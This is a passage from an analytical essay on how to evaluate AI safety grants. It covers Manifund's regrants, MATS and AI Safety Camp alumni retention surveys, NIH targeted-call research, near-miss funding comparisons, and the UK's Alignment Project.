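Richardson's admission weakens Manifund's conclusion less than it might seem to. In the startup calculation, the regrantors get 24% of Timaeus's value because they supplied 24% of its money in 2023. A counterfactual estimate instead uses the chance that Timaeus would never have got going without them. If that chance was 10%, the grant was responsible on average for a tenth of the $32 million, or $3.2 million. To reach $5.2 million, the chance would have to be about 16%, or 24% if we count only the unconditional part of Resolution's grant. "Probably" is compatible with either figure. These estimates still treat Coefficient Giving's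 dollars as benefits, which remains a problem, but they at least depend on something Hoogland and his colleagues could tell us, which is what they would have done that autumn if the regrantors had said no.

More likely, the grant helped the team start sooner, by months according to Hoogland. Manifund argued that even three months could be very valuable, citing the forecast *AI 2040*, in which the leading AI company has only a three-month lead when it fully automates AI research.

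A three-month head start in 2023 matters in that way only if it lasts until the critical moment. Resolution's founders said they launched when they did because AI models had just become good enough to help with theory. If so, the merger would probably have come in mid-2026 whether Timaeus had started in August or November 2023. The earlier start would have given Timaeus about 34 months of work before the merger instead of 31. That could be a good return on $143,200, since early results shape what a group does next and may have persuaded Irving's team to join. But it is a much smaller claim than saying the grant made Resolution exist three months sooner.

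Richardson judged other grants by the same standard, asking whether regranting had moved money to projects that would otherwise have gone without it. Three fitted less well:

| Recipient | Regrant | Richardson's concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, for a pilot of a new AI benchmark | $200,000 | The plans were confidential, Epoch already had large funders, and the benchmark might speed up AI progress |
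| Center for AI Safety, for a publishing platform later named AI Frontiers | $250,000 | The regrantor, Dan Hendrycks, ran the organisation he was funding |
| SaferAI, which studies how companies manage AI risks | $100,000 | It already had other funders, and its leaders might lack the experience to manage rapid growth |

Austin Chen, who co-runs Manifund, added that these weren't necessarily bad grants and that some of the recipients deserved far more money. He argued that regranting added little because other funders already knew how good these organisations were. Adam Gleave, who made the SaferAI grant, still supported it, partly because SaferAI could not take Open Philanthropy's money. Hendrycks objected that AI Frontiers was only a couple of weeks old. He suggested that Manifund look instead at his similar, earlier grant for WMDP, a test of dangerous knowledge in AI models, which had had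 more time to show results.

An evaluator who looked only at later funding would probably prefer these three grants to many riskier ones. Established organisations with several donors tend to keep raising money, so they count as successes by this measure even though an extra donor can change little.

### From a few successes to a rate

In an August fundraising appeal, Manifund (2026) wrote that because giving is hits-based, a few successes can prove the programme's value. Whether they do depends on how large they are, and plausible estimates for Timaeus range from below break-even to above it.

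The appeal also listed grants for WMDP, the news site ChinaTalk, the safety company Apollo Research, the interpretability site Neuronpedia and two individual researchers, Rob Long and Joseph Bloom. Manifund had asked the AI model Claude to rank all its regrants in hindsight, and included the top five and the eighth. Manifund disclosed this selection, and readers can check the full ranking, but the list still shows only top-ranked grants. The best of 201 funded projects will look impressive even if the regrantors chose no better than other informed donors would have.

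The startup method, which judges grants by later funding, would miss some of the successes. Bloom used his $25,000 to build software that many interpretability researchers now use, then took a job at AISI. WMDP became the standard test in research on making models forget dangerous knowledge. Neither needed a large round of funding to be useful. Apollo did raise a large round in 2026, and Manifund estimated its size at about $20 million and the return at roughly ten times. But that money went into a company, so the investors may have been judging its likely profits as well as its contribution to safety. Apollo had also raised $2 million before the regrants, and Manifund called this grant less exciting for that reason.

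To find out how often early grants lead to more funding, an evaluator needs a list of every grant from a given period. Manifund makes this unusually easy because it publishes the regrantor, recipient, amount and reasons for each grant, and steers grants that can't be made public to other funders. It counted 54 projects that received grants in 2023, with the grants totaling $2.012 million. By the end of 2026, all of these projects will have had at least three years to raise more money.

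The appeal lists five of these as having attracted later funding: Timaeus, ChinaTalk, Neuronpedia, Apollo, and Long's research, which led to Eleos AI, an organisation that has raised over $2 million. The success rate is therefore at least 9% by number of projects and about a quarter by money granted. The true rate could be far higher, because nobody has reported on the other 49 projects. Until someone checks them, an evaluator should give the lowest and highest possible rates, as with the grants that Sempere couldn't trace.

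The evaluator would have to define success before looking at the later funding. One reasonable rule is that a project succeeds if, within three years, it raises at least five times its regrant from funders who had not supported it before. The fivefold threshold is arbitrary, so the evaluator should also report results for thresholds of two and ten times the regrant. Excluding earlier supporters removes some of the double counting, but it doesn't remove the influence of one funder on another. The evaluator would need a separate rule for individuals like Bloom, who may take a job rather than raise money.

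The share of funded projects that later found new donors should also be compared with the share among similar unfunded projects. Manifund leaves failed proposals on its site, such as Ruthenis's *Novel research agenda towards a comprehensive theory of interpretability*, which raised nothing there. If half the funded projects later found new donors and so did 45% of similar unfunded ones, the early grants made little difference to fundraising. If the second figure were 10%, the grants either made a large difference or went to much better projects. An evaluator could partly separate these explanations by having experts rate the original proposals without knowing which were funded, then comparing funded and unfunded proposals with similar ratings. Because experts agree poorly about proposals like these, this would take several raters and still be imprecise.

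The Survival and Flourishing Fund already runs a version of this test on its own early grants. *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* describes how about 40 people can recommend fast grants from budgets that average $500,000. The fund's next panel values each grant without the person who recommended it, and the fund adjusts that person's budget accordingly. In the fund's example, someone with a $200,000 budget recommends a $50,000 grant. The panel values the grant at $33,000 in units of its most valuable dollar. Tallinn has decided to pay three times the panel's valuation, so $99,000 is added back, bringing the budget to $249,000.

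This scheme avoids two of the faults in Manifund's calculation. It covers the disappointing grants as well as the successes, and it values the original $50,000 instead of the amount the grantee raises next. But it still measures a later panel's opinion. The fund itself advises anyone who wants a bigger budget to make grants that the next panel will consider highly valuable.

Manifund rewards its regrantors less formally, but with a similar effect. Its *Who we'd like as regrantors* recommends people partly for their early grants to groups such as Timaeus and Apollo. Marcus Abramovitch gets credit for both, and for Bloom. Three successes are better evidence of judgement than one, but how much better depends on how his other grants turned out. Kidd also gets credit for Timaeus, although Hubinger supplied most of the money.

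If Manifund gives larger budgets to regrantors whose grantees raise the most money, regrantors have a reason to back projects that bigger funders are about to support anyway, which are the projects that need them least. Manifund could counter this by having regrantors forecast, in the explanation they already publish, how likely the project is to go ahead without the grant and how long it would otherwise be delayed. For Timaeus, a forecast from August 2023 would now be more useful than the 53-fold calculation.

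## Training stipends and fellowships: whether funded researchers stay in AI safety

Joseph Bloom's move to AISI earns nothing under Manifund's startup method, but an evaluator measuring retention would count it as a success.

Retention matters most to a funder who thinks too few people work on a problem. A $50,000 stipend pays for about a year of one person's time. If a university then pays that person to work on the problem for another ten years, the stipend has helped to reduce the shortage for far longer than if the person had left when the money ran out.

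Most published retention figures come from training programmes, which have a reason to track their participants because they exist to produce researchers. Research calls fund projects, and reviews of them have mostly counted papers. The retention figures therefore describe people near the start of their careers and are a poor guide to what an established professor will do when a grant ends.

### MATS's survey of its alumni

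MATS pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for about three months. For summer 2026, MATS offered a $15,000 stipend for 12 weeks, plus housing, meals and $12,000 for computing. Its most recent full alumni report appears to be *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024), which draws on a survey of people from its first four programmes, held between the winter of 2021–22 and the summer of 2023. Seventy-two people (46%) replied.

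Of these respondents, 49% said they had a job or internship in AI alignment or control (methods for keeping an AI system safe even if it has the wrong goals). Another 29% were doing alignment research independently. These two groups make up the 78% that people usually quote as the retention rate. One person chose AI capabilities (work to make AI systems more powerful), and about a fifth chose something else.

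Respondents chose their own category, so each decided what counted as "AI safety work". Among those who also described what they were doing, one was starting an AI safety company, one had joined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and another had returned to a doctorate at Imperial College to develop an idea from MATS. A fourth was a postdoctoral researcher on other topics who still thought about alignment in their spare time. A respondent in that position who interpreted the alignment category broadly might have chosen it.

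The survey went out in early to mid-2024, so some respondents had finished about two years earlier and others less than a year earlier. The 78% figure combines both groups, so it doesn't measure whether people leave AI safety over time.

### The 85 people who did not reply

If the 72 alumni who replied were 46% of the total, there were about 157 alumni, and about 85 did not reply. Of the 72 who replied, 56 were working on alignment. The retention rate for the whole group also depends on what the other roughly 85 were doing.

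| Assumption about the 85 | Alumni working on alignment | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| All had left | 56 of 157 | 36% |
| They stayed half as often as respondents | 89 of 157 | 57% |
| They stayed as often as respondents | 122 of 157 | 78% |
| All had stayed | 141 of 157 | 90% |

The gap between the lowest and highest figures is 54 percentage points, the share of alumni who did not answer. A larger programme with the same response rate would have the same gap.

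People who have left a field have less reason to fill in a survey about it, so the true figure was probably below 78%, though not necessarily far below. When a reader asked about jobs at AI companies, MATS replied that it was separately looking up where each alumnus worked, since this is usually public. In a 2026 recruitment notice, MATS said that 80% of alumni who had graduated before 2025 were working directly in AI safety or security. If that figure comes from looking everyone up, survey non-response should have little effect on it. Readers would need to know how many people MATS looked for, how many it found and how it classified their jobs to judge the figure.

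*Where do MATS alumni go?*, a newer, unsigned analysis of 123 survey replies from the third quarter of 2025, provides weaker evidence. Successful alumni were more likely to reply, according to the analysis, which treats its results as an upper bound. MATS counted 446 past fellows when it advertised its summer 2026 programme, so perhaps a little over a quarter replied. Even if every respondent worked in AI safety, the share among all alumni could be anywhere from 28% to 100%. The analysis also gives inconsistent figures. Its summary puts 50 to 80% or more of respondents at AI safety organisations, but every cohort in its table is at 83% or higher.

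### Tracing people instead of asking them

AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into small teams that work on a project with a mentor for a few weeks. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* (2024) began with a survey that only 24 of the 249 participants answered. Seventeen of the 24 (71%) worked on AI safety or had a side project in it. Because the other 225 didn't answer, the share among all participants could be anywhere from 7% to 97%.

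So Arb Research also looked up 101 participants from three earlier camps, whether or not they had answered. It found 21 who had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp but had published something afterwards, not counting the camp project and anything that followed directly from it. It then removed those with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, because they might well have moved into safety anyway. That left eight people, or 7.9% of the 101, who had plausibly changed direction because of the camp.

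Asked directly in the survey, four of the 24 respondents said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. Another eight said it had nudged them, but thought they were already heading that way. If the camp wasn't pivotal for anyone who didn't reply, the rate falls to four in 249, or 1.6%. Arb Research estimated the rate at 5–10%, with 70% confidence in that range.

Looking people up removes most of the response problem but adds other errors. The 21 would not include someone who moved into policy or joined a company that rarely publishes, and the second step would remove an experienced AI researcher whom the camp did redirect. But the count would include a student who was about to publish a first paper anyway, so eight is not a strict minimum.

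The evaluators also had ties to the camp. Its organisers commissioned the study and commented on a draft. Arb Research disclosed that both its directors were alumni of the camp with friends in its community, though it said that Sam Holton had carried out the investigation independently. One of the directors, Gavin Leech, was also among the four or five respondents who called the camp pivotal (the report gives both numbers).

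These small numbers greatly affect the apparent cost of a new researcher. The camp had proposed to spend $60,000 to $300,000 a year, and Arb Research assumed about 100 participants. At a rate of 5–10%, each additional researcher costs between $6,000 and $60,000. At 1.6%, the range is roughly $37,000 to $190,000. Arb Research compared the camp with the Long-Term Future Fund's stipends for learning the field, which averaged $53,000 a year, and generously assumed that every stipend produced a researcher who would otherwise have been lost. If only one in four did, the cost would be $212,000 per researcher.

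### Committed before they applied

In the camp's survey, 71% of respondents were active in AI safety, but only 17% said the camp had been pivotal. Most of the difference comes from selecting people who would have worked in the field anyway. For example, if a programme admits 100 people and 80 are still in the field three years later, but 70 would have been there without it, the programme added 10. A less selective programme with only 40 still in the field, 20 of whom would have been there anyway, added twice as many.

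Many AI safety fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, wrote some years ago that the programme accepted about 15% of applicants and that many of those it rejected were very capable researchers or engineers, some with experience in AI safety. Kidd thought that without such programmes, junior researchers would apply for grants, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answered their emails. Some would succeed, and they would probably be the people selective programmes most want to admit.

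A partial remedy is to record people's plans before they start. The staff of an introductory online course on AI safety compared the plans of 342 alumni in January 2022 with what they did later. They found that 123 were working roughly full-time in the field, 18 of whom had already been doing so. Of the other 105, 85 had wanted to work in AI safety when they applied and had some idea of how to get there. The other 20 had shown no interest, and the staff believed that most of them would not be in the field without the course. So more than a third of the alumni worked in AI safety, but only about 6% had clearly changed direction, which is close to Arb Research's estimate for the camp.

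The programmes helped some people who were already committed to AI safety. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal (2026), who funds training programmes at Coefficient Giving, collected accounts from people now in the field. Marius Hobbhahn first read about AI risk in 2015 and did a master's and a doctorate to prepare for safety work. He joined MATS in early 2023 and then founded Apollo Research, which he says "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". He would very likely have stayed in AI safety without the programme, so even a perfect measure of retention would show almost no effect in his case. Julian Hazell, who now makes AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving, says he would probably have reached the field eventually, but that a career grant and a fellowship made him useful much sooner. Bergal says she partly cherry-picked these accounts, so they can't be used to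 estimate how often programmes have such effects.

Funders can also ask people already in the field what brought them there. In 2023, Bergal's team surveyed 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. When asked for their four main influences, 60% named a programme or organisation that the team funded. University groups were named most often, by 25%, and only six people named MATS, which was still small. Bergal notes that her team found some respondents through organisations it funds, and that a survey from a funder may have prompted people to think of its grantees. This method also misses people who completed a programme and then left the field, so it cannot produce a retention rate.

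In the 2024 survey, 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without the stipend, which was then $4,800 a month. For them, the money made the programme more comfortable but did not affect whether they came. If a programme stopped paying stipends, it would still lose many of the other 70% and would favour people with savings.

### Following the people who were turned down

A comparison with rejected applicants would be better evidence than any of this, but no AI safety training programme seems to have published one, although the data exist. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the programme's admissions, reports about 2,200 applicants for summer 2026, about 120 offers and a waiting list of 63. Its main findings concern how to choose fellows and don't cover what happened to the people MATS rejected.

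A comparison with people who were not admitted could start with the waiting list, because those on it resemble the last people admitted, just as near-miss applicants in medical research resemble those who were narrowly accepted. Admission also seems to be partly luck, since application materials explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings in three earlier cohorts.

An evaluator would have to trace both admitted and rejected applicants through public profiles, because rejected applicants have little reason to answer a programme's surveys. Whoever classified the jobs should not know who had been admitted. The evaluator would also need to record which rejected applicants got in later or joined another fellowship. Without that record, the evaluator would be comparing MATS with a mixture of no training, delayed training and training elsewhere.

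One cohort would be too small to reliably detect a ten-point difference in retention between fellows and waitlisted applicants. If 80% of 120 fellows stayed in the field and 60% of 63 waitlisted applicants did, the difference would be 20 points, with a margin of error of about 14 points either way. Pooling three cohorts of this size would cut the margin to about eight points.

Rejection can also change what people do. Yale EA, a student group that runs a fellowship on effective altruism, saw little point in measuring how engaged its rejected applicants later became, partly because being turned down may put people off. Suppose 80% of fellows stay in the field and 50% of similar rejected applicants do, but 60% of both groups would have stayed without the programme. Comparing the two groups would put the programme's effect on fellows at 30 percentage points, when it was actually 20. The other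 ten points come from rejected applicants who were discouraged. The Swedish study of targeted calls suggests that such a comparison could also understate the effect, because applying may itself draw people towards a topic even if they are turned down.

### What counts as staying

MATS generally counted people on the safety teams of AI companies as working on alignment. That suits a funder who wants more safety research of any kind, but is less useful to one who wants to fill a particular gap, because the company now decides what the person works on. Someone trained to study deceptive AI may end up testing filters for a product, and the survey would still record them as retained even though they no longer work on the problem the funder wanted to address.

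Retention is also harder to interpret for independent researchers, because many live on grants, often from the few funders who paid for their training. Their retention therefore partly measures whether those funders kept paying. If they are not counted as retained, the MATS figure falls from 78% to 49%, and the possible range for all alumni becomes 22% to 76%. One respondent, who had been applying for safety jobs for years, found short-term grants too stressful to live on again.

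Few survey respondents moved into capabilities work, but the count depends on who is included. MATS first reported 7%, then corrected this to 1.4% after finding that it had included two people from outside the period. It also left out two others who had first answered in September 2024. Adding them would make it three people in 74, or 4.1%, which MATS considered misleading because other alumni had also replied late. MATS published descriptions of all three jobs. Only one was plainly a capabilities job, on the pretraining team at Anthropic (pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model). The other two were "alignment and pretraining" at Anthropic and work on safety-minded startups at an incubator.

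Among survey respondents, 35 were employed in safety for each one in capabilities. In MATS's longer-running career data, the ratio is eight to one. Later cohorts may account for some of the difference, but it could also arise if people who had gone into capabilities work were less likely to fill in the survey.

Defenders of training programmes argue that losing some trainees to capabilities research is acceptable because the safety field is so much smaller. If there were 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, a programme that sent 500 people to each side would still improve the ratio from ten to one to seven to one. This argument holds only if the ratio is what matters and safety researchers don't speed up AI development themselves. Critics think some alignment work does speed it up, by making models more useful without making much more powerful ones safe. An evaluator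 can't resolve that dispute, but can report moves into capabilities research separately so that readers can decide how much weight to give them.

A professor can leave AI safety without changing jobs by drifting back to earlier topics, as Madsen and Nielsen's grantees tended to. A professor may also never have joined the field, if the funded project was existing work under a new label. A yes-or-no question about whether professors work on AI safety would treat one with a single student on a safety problem the same as one who had moved a whole laboratory to it. Asking what share of their time goes to the problem, or checking several years of their papers, would distinguish the two.

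### One year or several?

In 2023, a reader of the Long-Term Future Fund's report on its recent grants asked what fraction of people with "upskilling" grants, which pay for learning the field, were doing useful work in it several years later. One of the fund's managers replied that the fund had nothing public on this but was working on retrospective evaluations, preferably with outside groups to reduce bias. The manager said there was little evidence on effects after several years because the fund had been making these grants for only one or two years, but that recipients often moved into useful work quickly.

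Someone pointed out that the fund had made such a grant in early 2019. The manager accepted the correction, explained that the fund had made many of them only more recently, and promised to pass the early ones to the evaluation team. The reader who had asked then said that good results over a shorter period would be enough. They had said "several years" to avoid missing slow effects, not because they worried that people would leave.

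A check after a year or so can often show how soon a grant gets someone into the field. In the 2026 discussion of Bergal's article, one participant said that many people, including some university students, start useful work within a year of getting involved. But a check that early can't show how long they will stay. Suppose two programmes each have 80% of their alumni in AI safety after one year, so they look equally successful at that point. If the first then loses 5% of those remaining each year and the second loses 25%, after four more years the first will have about 65% of its alumni still in the field and the second about 25%.

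A funder who expects the most important decisions about AI to be made within two or three years might reasonably care only about the first follow-up. For other funders, a later follow-up will soon be possible, because the people who received upskilling grants in 2022 are now about four years past their awards and the fund knows all their names.

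## Targeted calls at the US National Institutes of Health: comparing winners with near-misses

No AI safety funder seems to have published a comparison between the people it funded and the people it narrowly turned down. Other sciences have several such comparisons, because their large funders score every application and keep the records. One of these funders, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), also issues many targeted calls for medical research. An economist has used those calls to measure how much money it takes to get a researcher to change topic, which reviewers of AI safety grants could only guess at.

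Most scientists who apply to the NIH propose their own topics in open competitions. The agency also issues requests for applications, which describe the research it wants and set money aside for it. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) studies how scientists respond to these requests. NIH staff repeatedly told Myers that they wrote the requests to fill "portfolio gaps", areas where the agency had no active grants. Politics also influences the requests. After the Zika outbreak of 2016–17, Congress asked for research on the virus, and the NIH included it in a request that also covered many other pathogens.

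### What it costs to move a scientist

Myers needed a number for how far each call was from a scientist's earlier work. He took it from a formula developed to find related articles in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. The formula gives each topic in a document a weight, multiplies the weights that two documents give the same topic, and adds up the results:

similarity of A and B = sum over all topics of (weight in A × weight in B)

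A topic's weight rises with how often it comes up in the document and is inversely proportional to the square root of its frequency across all documents. A topic found in one document in 10,000 therefore gets ten times the weight of an equally prominent topic found in one in 100. Because the score multiplies the two documents' weights, sharing the rarer topic adds 100 times as much. Two papers that repeatedly discuss the same obscure virus therefore gain much more similarity than two that both mention patients, which adds very little.

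Myers then examined about 20 million pairs of one scientist and one call, and found that about one in 1,800 led to an application. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect on whether a scientist applied as being at the 80th percentile.

The effect of money was harder to isolate, because a call that offers more money also attracts more rivals. Myers first predicted how likely each scientist was to apply, then added up these predictions to estimate how many rivals each applicant would expect. When he accounted for expected rivals, the estimated effect of money rose by about 70% in one version of the analysis.

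Comparing the two effects shows that expected funding has to quadruple to get a scientist to move one standard deviation further from their earlier work. The abstract of an earlier draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), gives the increase as an extra $1 million a year, which implies that the scientist would otherwise have expected about $330,000. Expected funding is the award size multiplied by the chance of winning, so a funder could also quadruple it by doubling both.

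One standard deviation is a small move. Myers gives the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A very similar next project would be a dengue vaccine trial in the same species. A project one standard deviation further away would be a vaccine against simian immunodeficiency virus, a relative of HIV, again in rhesus monkeys. The scientist would want four times the expected funding to choose this project over the dengue trial. This is partly because a single piece of laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000. The rest of the reason is what scientists already know and what they like to work on.

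Some of the extra money may compensate scientists for doing unappealing work, as well as for the distance they move. A call that fills a gap funds work they have been avoiding, perhaps because it is difficult or dull. An AI safety funder would have to pay for both the distance and the lack of appeal, so the estimate is still relevant, but it could overstate the cost of moving someone to an equally attractive topic. If applicants described old work in the language of the call, however, the formula would count a change of direction that had not happened, and a real change would cost more than Myers estimated.

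If a similar exchange rate holds in AI research, small grants will not persuade established researchers to change topics. Many projects in the Future of Life Institute's 2015 call received about $60,000 a year. At that rate, a professor who could expect $60,000 a year for continuing with familiar work would need about $240,000 a year to make even a modest change. The American Economic Association's summary stresses how costly it is to redirect researchers once their careers have begun. A funder may therefore get more new work on a neglected problem by training newcomers than by paying professors to switch, although Myers did not measure what newcomers would cost.

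### What the targeted grants produced

First-year awards under the NIH's targeted calls were about 9% larger than open awards in the same research area and period, or 22% larger when Myers compared awards to the same scientist. These awards were far short of four times the usual amount, so unless applicants also had a much better chance of winning, most of them must already have been working close to the topic.

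A call that mostly attracts researchers from nearby fields can still be worth running if they do good work. In the published paper, Myers concludes that scientists who pursue targeted grants are more productive, and that this may more than offset the extra cost of targeting. He was more cautious in the 2018 draft, where the costs and benefits of targeted and open research were about equal. A funder should probably conclude that targeting is not obviously wasteful, but not that it is clearly better.

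Applicants to both kinds of competition had previously published about 17 papers as first or last author. After the decision, applicants to targeted calls averaged 10.3 such papers and applicants to open competitions averaged 9.0. These averages include rejected applicants, so much of the difference may come from who applied. *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?* (Dinerstein, 2019) reports an estimate from the draft that the grants themselves increased publications by 16 to 24%. Winning also led scientists to publish in slightly more prominent journals, but Myers found no statistically significant difference between targeted and open grants on that measure.

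Dinerstein adds that many researchers returned to their main interests once the award ended, much as Madsen and Nielsen's British grantees did. The awards did produce extra papers, but they would have disappointed a funder hoping to build a lasting field. The funder may also have chosen the wrong research gap to fill. Coburn, in *Why researchers change direction*, notes that targeting biomedical research has mostly meant targeting diseases, and that some diseases now receive more money than others relative to the harm they do worldwide.

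### Comparing the two sides of the line

Near-miss studies use a method called regression discontinuity. In a hypothetical call, a panel scores 200 applications from 0 to 100 and has money for 60, and the lowest funded score is 81. An evaluator compares only the applicants who scored 81 to 83 with those who scored 78 to 80. If the funded applicants publish 12 papers each over the next five years and the unfunded ones publish 11, the grant seems to have added about one paper per applicant.

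Applicants with higher scores tend to publish more even without a grant, so even this narrow comparison slightly favours the winners. The evaluator therefore plots the number of papers against scores, fits a line on each side of the cutoff, and measures the gap between the two lines at the cutoff. If the number of papers rises smoothly with scores and doesn't jump at 81, the grants added nothing to output, even if the winners published more on average.

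This comparison works only if applicants just above and just below the line are alike in everything except the award. That is plausible when reviewers can't reliably separate similar proposals, and the safety researchers in Baig and colleagues' experiment agreed on such proposals barely more often than chance. An evaluator can partly check the assumption by comparing the applicants' publications from before the decision. The grant can't have affected those papers, so a jump at the cutoff would mean that the two groups already differed.

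Funders often break the assumption by choosing out of score order. A programme manager who skips a proposal at 82 and funds one at 79 may know something the reviewers didn't, in which case the winners would have been better from the start. The usual remedy is to compare everyone just above the line with everyone just below it, whether or not they were funded. If 70% of those just above and 20% of those just below were funded, crossing the line raised the chance of an award by 50 percentage points. If the group above then published half a paper more on average, each award added an average of one paper (0.5 divided by 0.5). The calculation assumes that scoring above the line brings no other advantage, such as a university promoting people who scored well.

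Evaluators can also bias the comparison by following only some of the applicants. In several European and North American programmes, narrowly rejected applicants who later reapplied had better-cited papers than narrow winners who reapplied, which made it look as though rejection had improved their work. The advantage disappeared when researchers counted everyone near the funding cutoff, including those who never reapplied. The rejected applicants had probably reapplied mainly when their work was going well. Evaluators who study only the rejected AI safety applicants still working in the field could be misled in the same way.

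Even a sound comparison covers only applicants near the funding cutoff, so it measures the value of the marginal grants and not of the best ones. It also cannot detect whether the call itself draws researchers to the topic if winners and losers both move towards it, as may have happened in Sweden. Myers could measure that effect because he included scientists who never applied.

### One extra paper in five years

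Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, applied this approach to the NIH's standard research grants, most of which fund topics the scientists choose. They found that an award of roughly $1.7 million led to only about one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%. Because the NIH does not fund strictly in score order, they made a correction of the kind described above.

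Jacob and Lefgren argue that many of the scientists who missed out found money elsewhere and carried on, which would make $1.7 million for one paper an overestimate of what research costs. The NIH also lets scientists revise a rejected application, whether from an open competition or a targeted call, and submit it to an open competition.

This replacement money can hide most of what a grant pays for. If research funding lets a scientist write five extra papers in five years, and 80% of narrow losers find equivalent funding, then winners gain five papers each and losers gain four on average. The comparison would show a difference of one paper, instead of the five it would show if no losers found other funding.

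Both numbers are useful to a funder. The estimate of one paper measures what the funder's decision changed for applicants near the cutoff, who had other options. But when losing applicants found replacement money, other researchers may have gone without it. To estimate the effect on a whole field, an evaluator would also have to count what that money would otherwise have funded. If the other funders would have spent it on equally good safety research, the original grant freed their money for that research, and the grant's benefit was closer to five papers than one.

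### Early winners keep winning

The "Matthew effect" is sociologists' term for the way past success makes further success more likely. In *The Matthew effect in science funding*, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) tested for it in a Dutch programme that gives €250,000 grants to scientists who recently finished a doctorate. The programme funds strictly in score order, which makes it unusually suitable for a near-miss comparison. Bol and colleagues compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers.

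| Later outcome | Narrow losers | Narrow winners |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for the programme's mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Held a full professorship in 2018 | 19% | 28% |

After eight years, the narrow winners had received more than twice as much from later Dutch and European grants as the narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000 that excludes the original €250,000 award. But Bol and colleagues found no jump at the funding cutoff in publications, citations or a combined index of the two. The first award seems to have helped researchers win more funding without measurably increasing their research output.

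Part of the reason is that losers applied for fewer later grants, though they had not left academia or moved abroad more often than winners. The table's figures imply that 44% of winners who applied for a mid-career grant got one, compared with 25% of losers who applied. If losers had applied as often as winners and still succeeded 25% of the time, about 15% of them would have won a mid-career grant instead of 10%. That would close about a third of the gap. The rest must come from winners' better chance per application. The first award may have impressed later reviewers, or the money may have given winners time to write better proposals.

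Evidence from British medical research supports the same conclusion. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* compared winners with rejected applicants, giving more weight to those who most resembled the winners, rather than comparing applicants on either side of a funding cutoff. Winning had no significant effect on papers or citations but had a large effect on research income.

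But the Dutch gap may be unusually wide. Other researchers repeated the near-miss comparison across 14 programmes run by six funders in Europe and North America. Overall, 26% of early winners won a later grant, compared with 15% of early losers. Among applicants near the funding line, 20% of winners and 18% of losers did. Most of the overall gap therefore reflected differences between the applicants, and the rest could have been chance. Winners were again more likely to reapply, but their later proposals did not score better. The effect was weaker at Canada's health research agency, possibly because it gives bridging grants to strong applicants it can't afford to fund.

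This makes follow-on funding weaker evidence that an early grant was well chosen. Among the Dutch applicants, 26% of even the lowest-ranked winners went on to win a much larger grant, compared with 10% of the near-misses, and most of that difference came from having won before. An evaluator who saw only the winners might have credited the panel with spotting talent. Manifund's startup calculation has no such comparison group, so it cannot separate the quality of Timaeus's work from the advantage of having been funded early.

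The Dutch award raised the chance of a full professorship by nearly half. That might still please a funder that wants researchers to stay in a field, because a professor can supervise students and teach a subject for decades. But if the unsuccessful applicants were equally good, the programme may mainly have determined who got the jobs. To tell whether the field grew, an evaluator would need to count all the professors in the field.

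### What an AI safety funder could copy

The Long-Term Future Fund is the obvious candidate for a near-miss study, because it scores applications and funds those above a threshold. It could privately give an outside researcher the original scores, a record of every decision that departed from the score ranking, and the names of all applicants near the threshold. Pooling several years of rounds would help, since a single AI safety call would usually have too few applicants near the threshold for a study to detect any but a very large effect.

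The 2015 call would be harder to study, because only Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute could supply the rejected proposals. A study should compare the projects that Open Philanthropy's money added with the proposals just below the new funding line.

A funder could also draw lots among applications that its reviewers cannot choose between. With 20 such applications and money for ten, the winners and losers would differ only by chance. A draw removes the worry about managers making exceptions, and it should reduce the quality of the funded work only slightly. It would not work for organisations that a funder's own staff helped to build, because there are no similar applicants that narrowly missed funding to compare them with.

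In principle, the effect of a rejection should be easier to see in AI safety than in biology, because a safety researcher may have only one or two other funders to apply to, while a biologist turned down by the NIH can often try elsewhere. But safety funding has grown so fast that an applicant who narrowly missed a grant in 2024 may easily have won one in 2026, and the comparison would then mostly measure the effect of a delay in funding.

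Waiting eight years, as Bol and colleagues did, would be of little use in a field where the Cybench benchmark became too easy in 18 months. An evaluator could instead ask, a year after the decision, whether each rejected project went ahead, who paid for it and how much smaller or later it was than planned. The answers would directly test Jacob and Lefgren's explanation, and collecting them would take a few dozen emails.

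Myers's exchange rate is less likely to carry over exactly. Machine learning researchers can often use the same computers and much of the same code on a new problem, so switching should be easier for them than for a biologist who needs a new laboratory. But AI companies compete for the same people, so a grant has to be attractive compared with a company salary as well as with other grants.

Company hiring also affects what an evaluator should count. A narrowly rejected applicant might join a company's safety team and publish nothing, but do more useful work than the grant would have paid for. Counting papers would then make the grant look more effective than it was. If the applicant instead joined a team building more powerful models, the grant's main benefit might have been keeping a similar winner out of that work, which a count of papers would miss. A near-miss study of AI safety grants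 therefore has to record where winners and near-misses work and on what, even if that takes longer than searching for their publications.

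## The UK's Alignment Project: planning an evaluation before results exist

A near-miss study of AI safety grants needs a large funding call, a record of the scores and a way to trace rejected applicants. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) probably has all three for the Alignment Project, its international call for research on AI alignment and control. Many of the projects are still running, so AISI can decide how to judge them before it knows the results.

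AISI launched the call on 30 July 2025 with about £15 million. It asked for research on how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and announced 60 awards in February 2026. By then, OpenAI, Microsoft and other new partners had helped raise the total to £27 million, an average of £450,000 per project.

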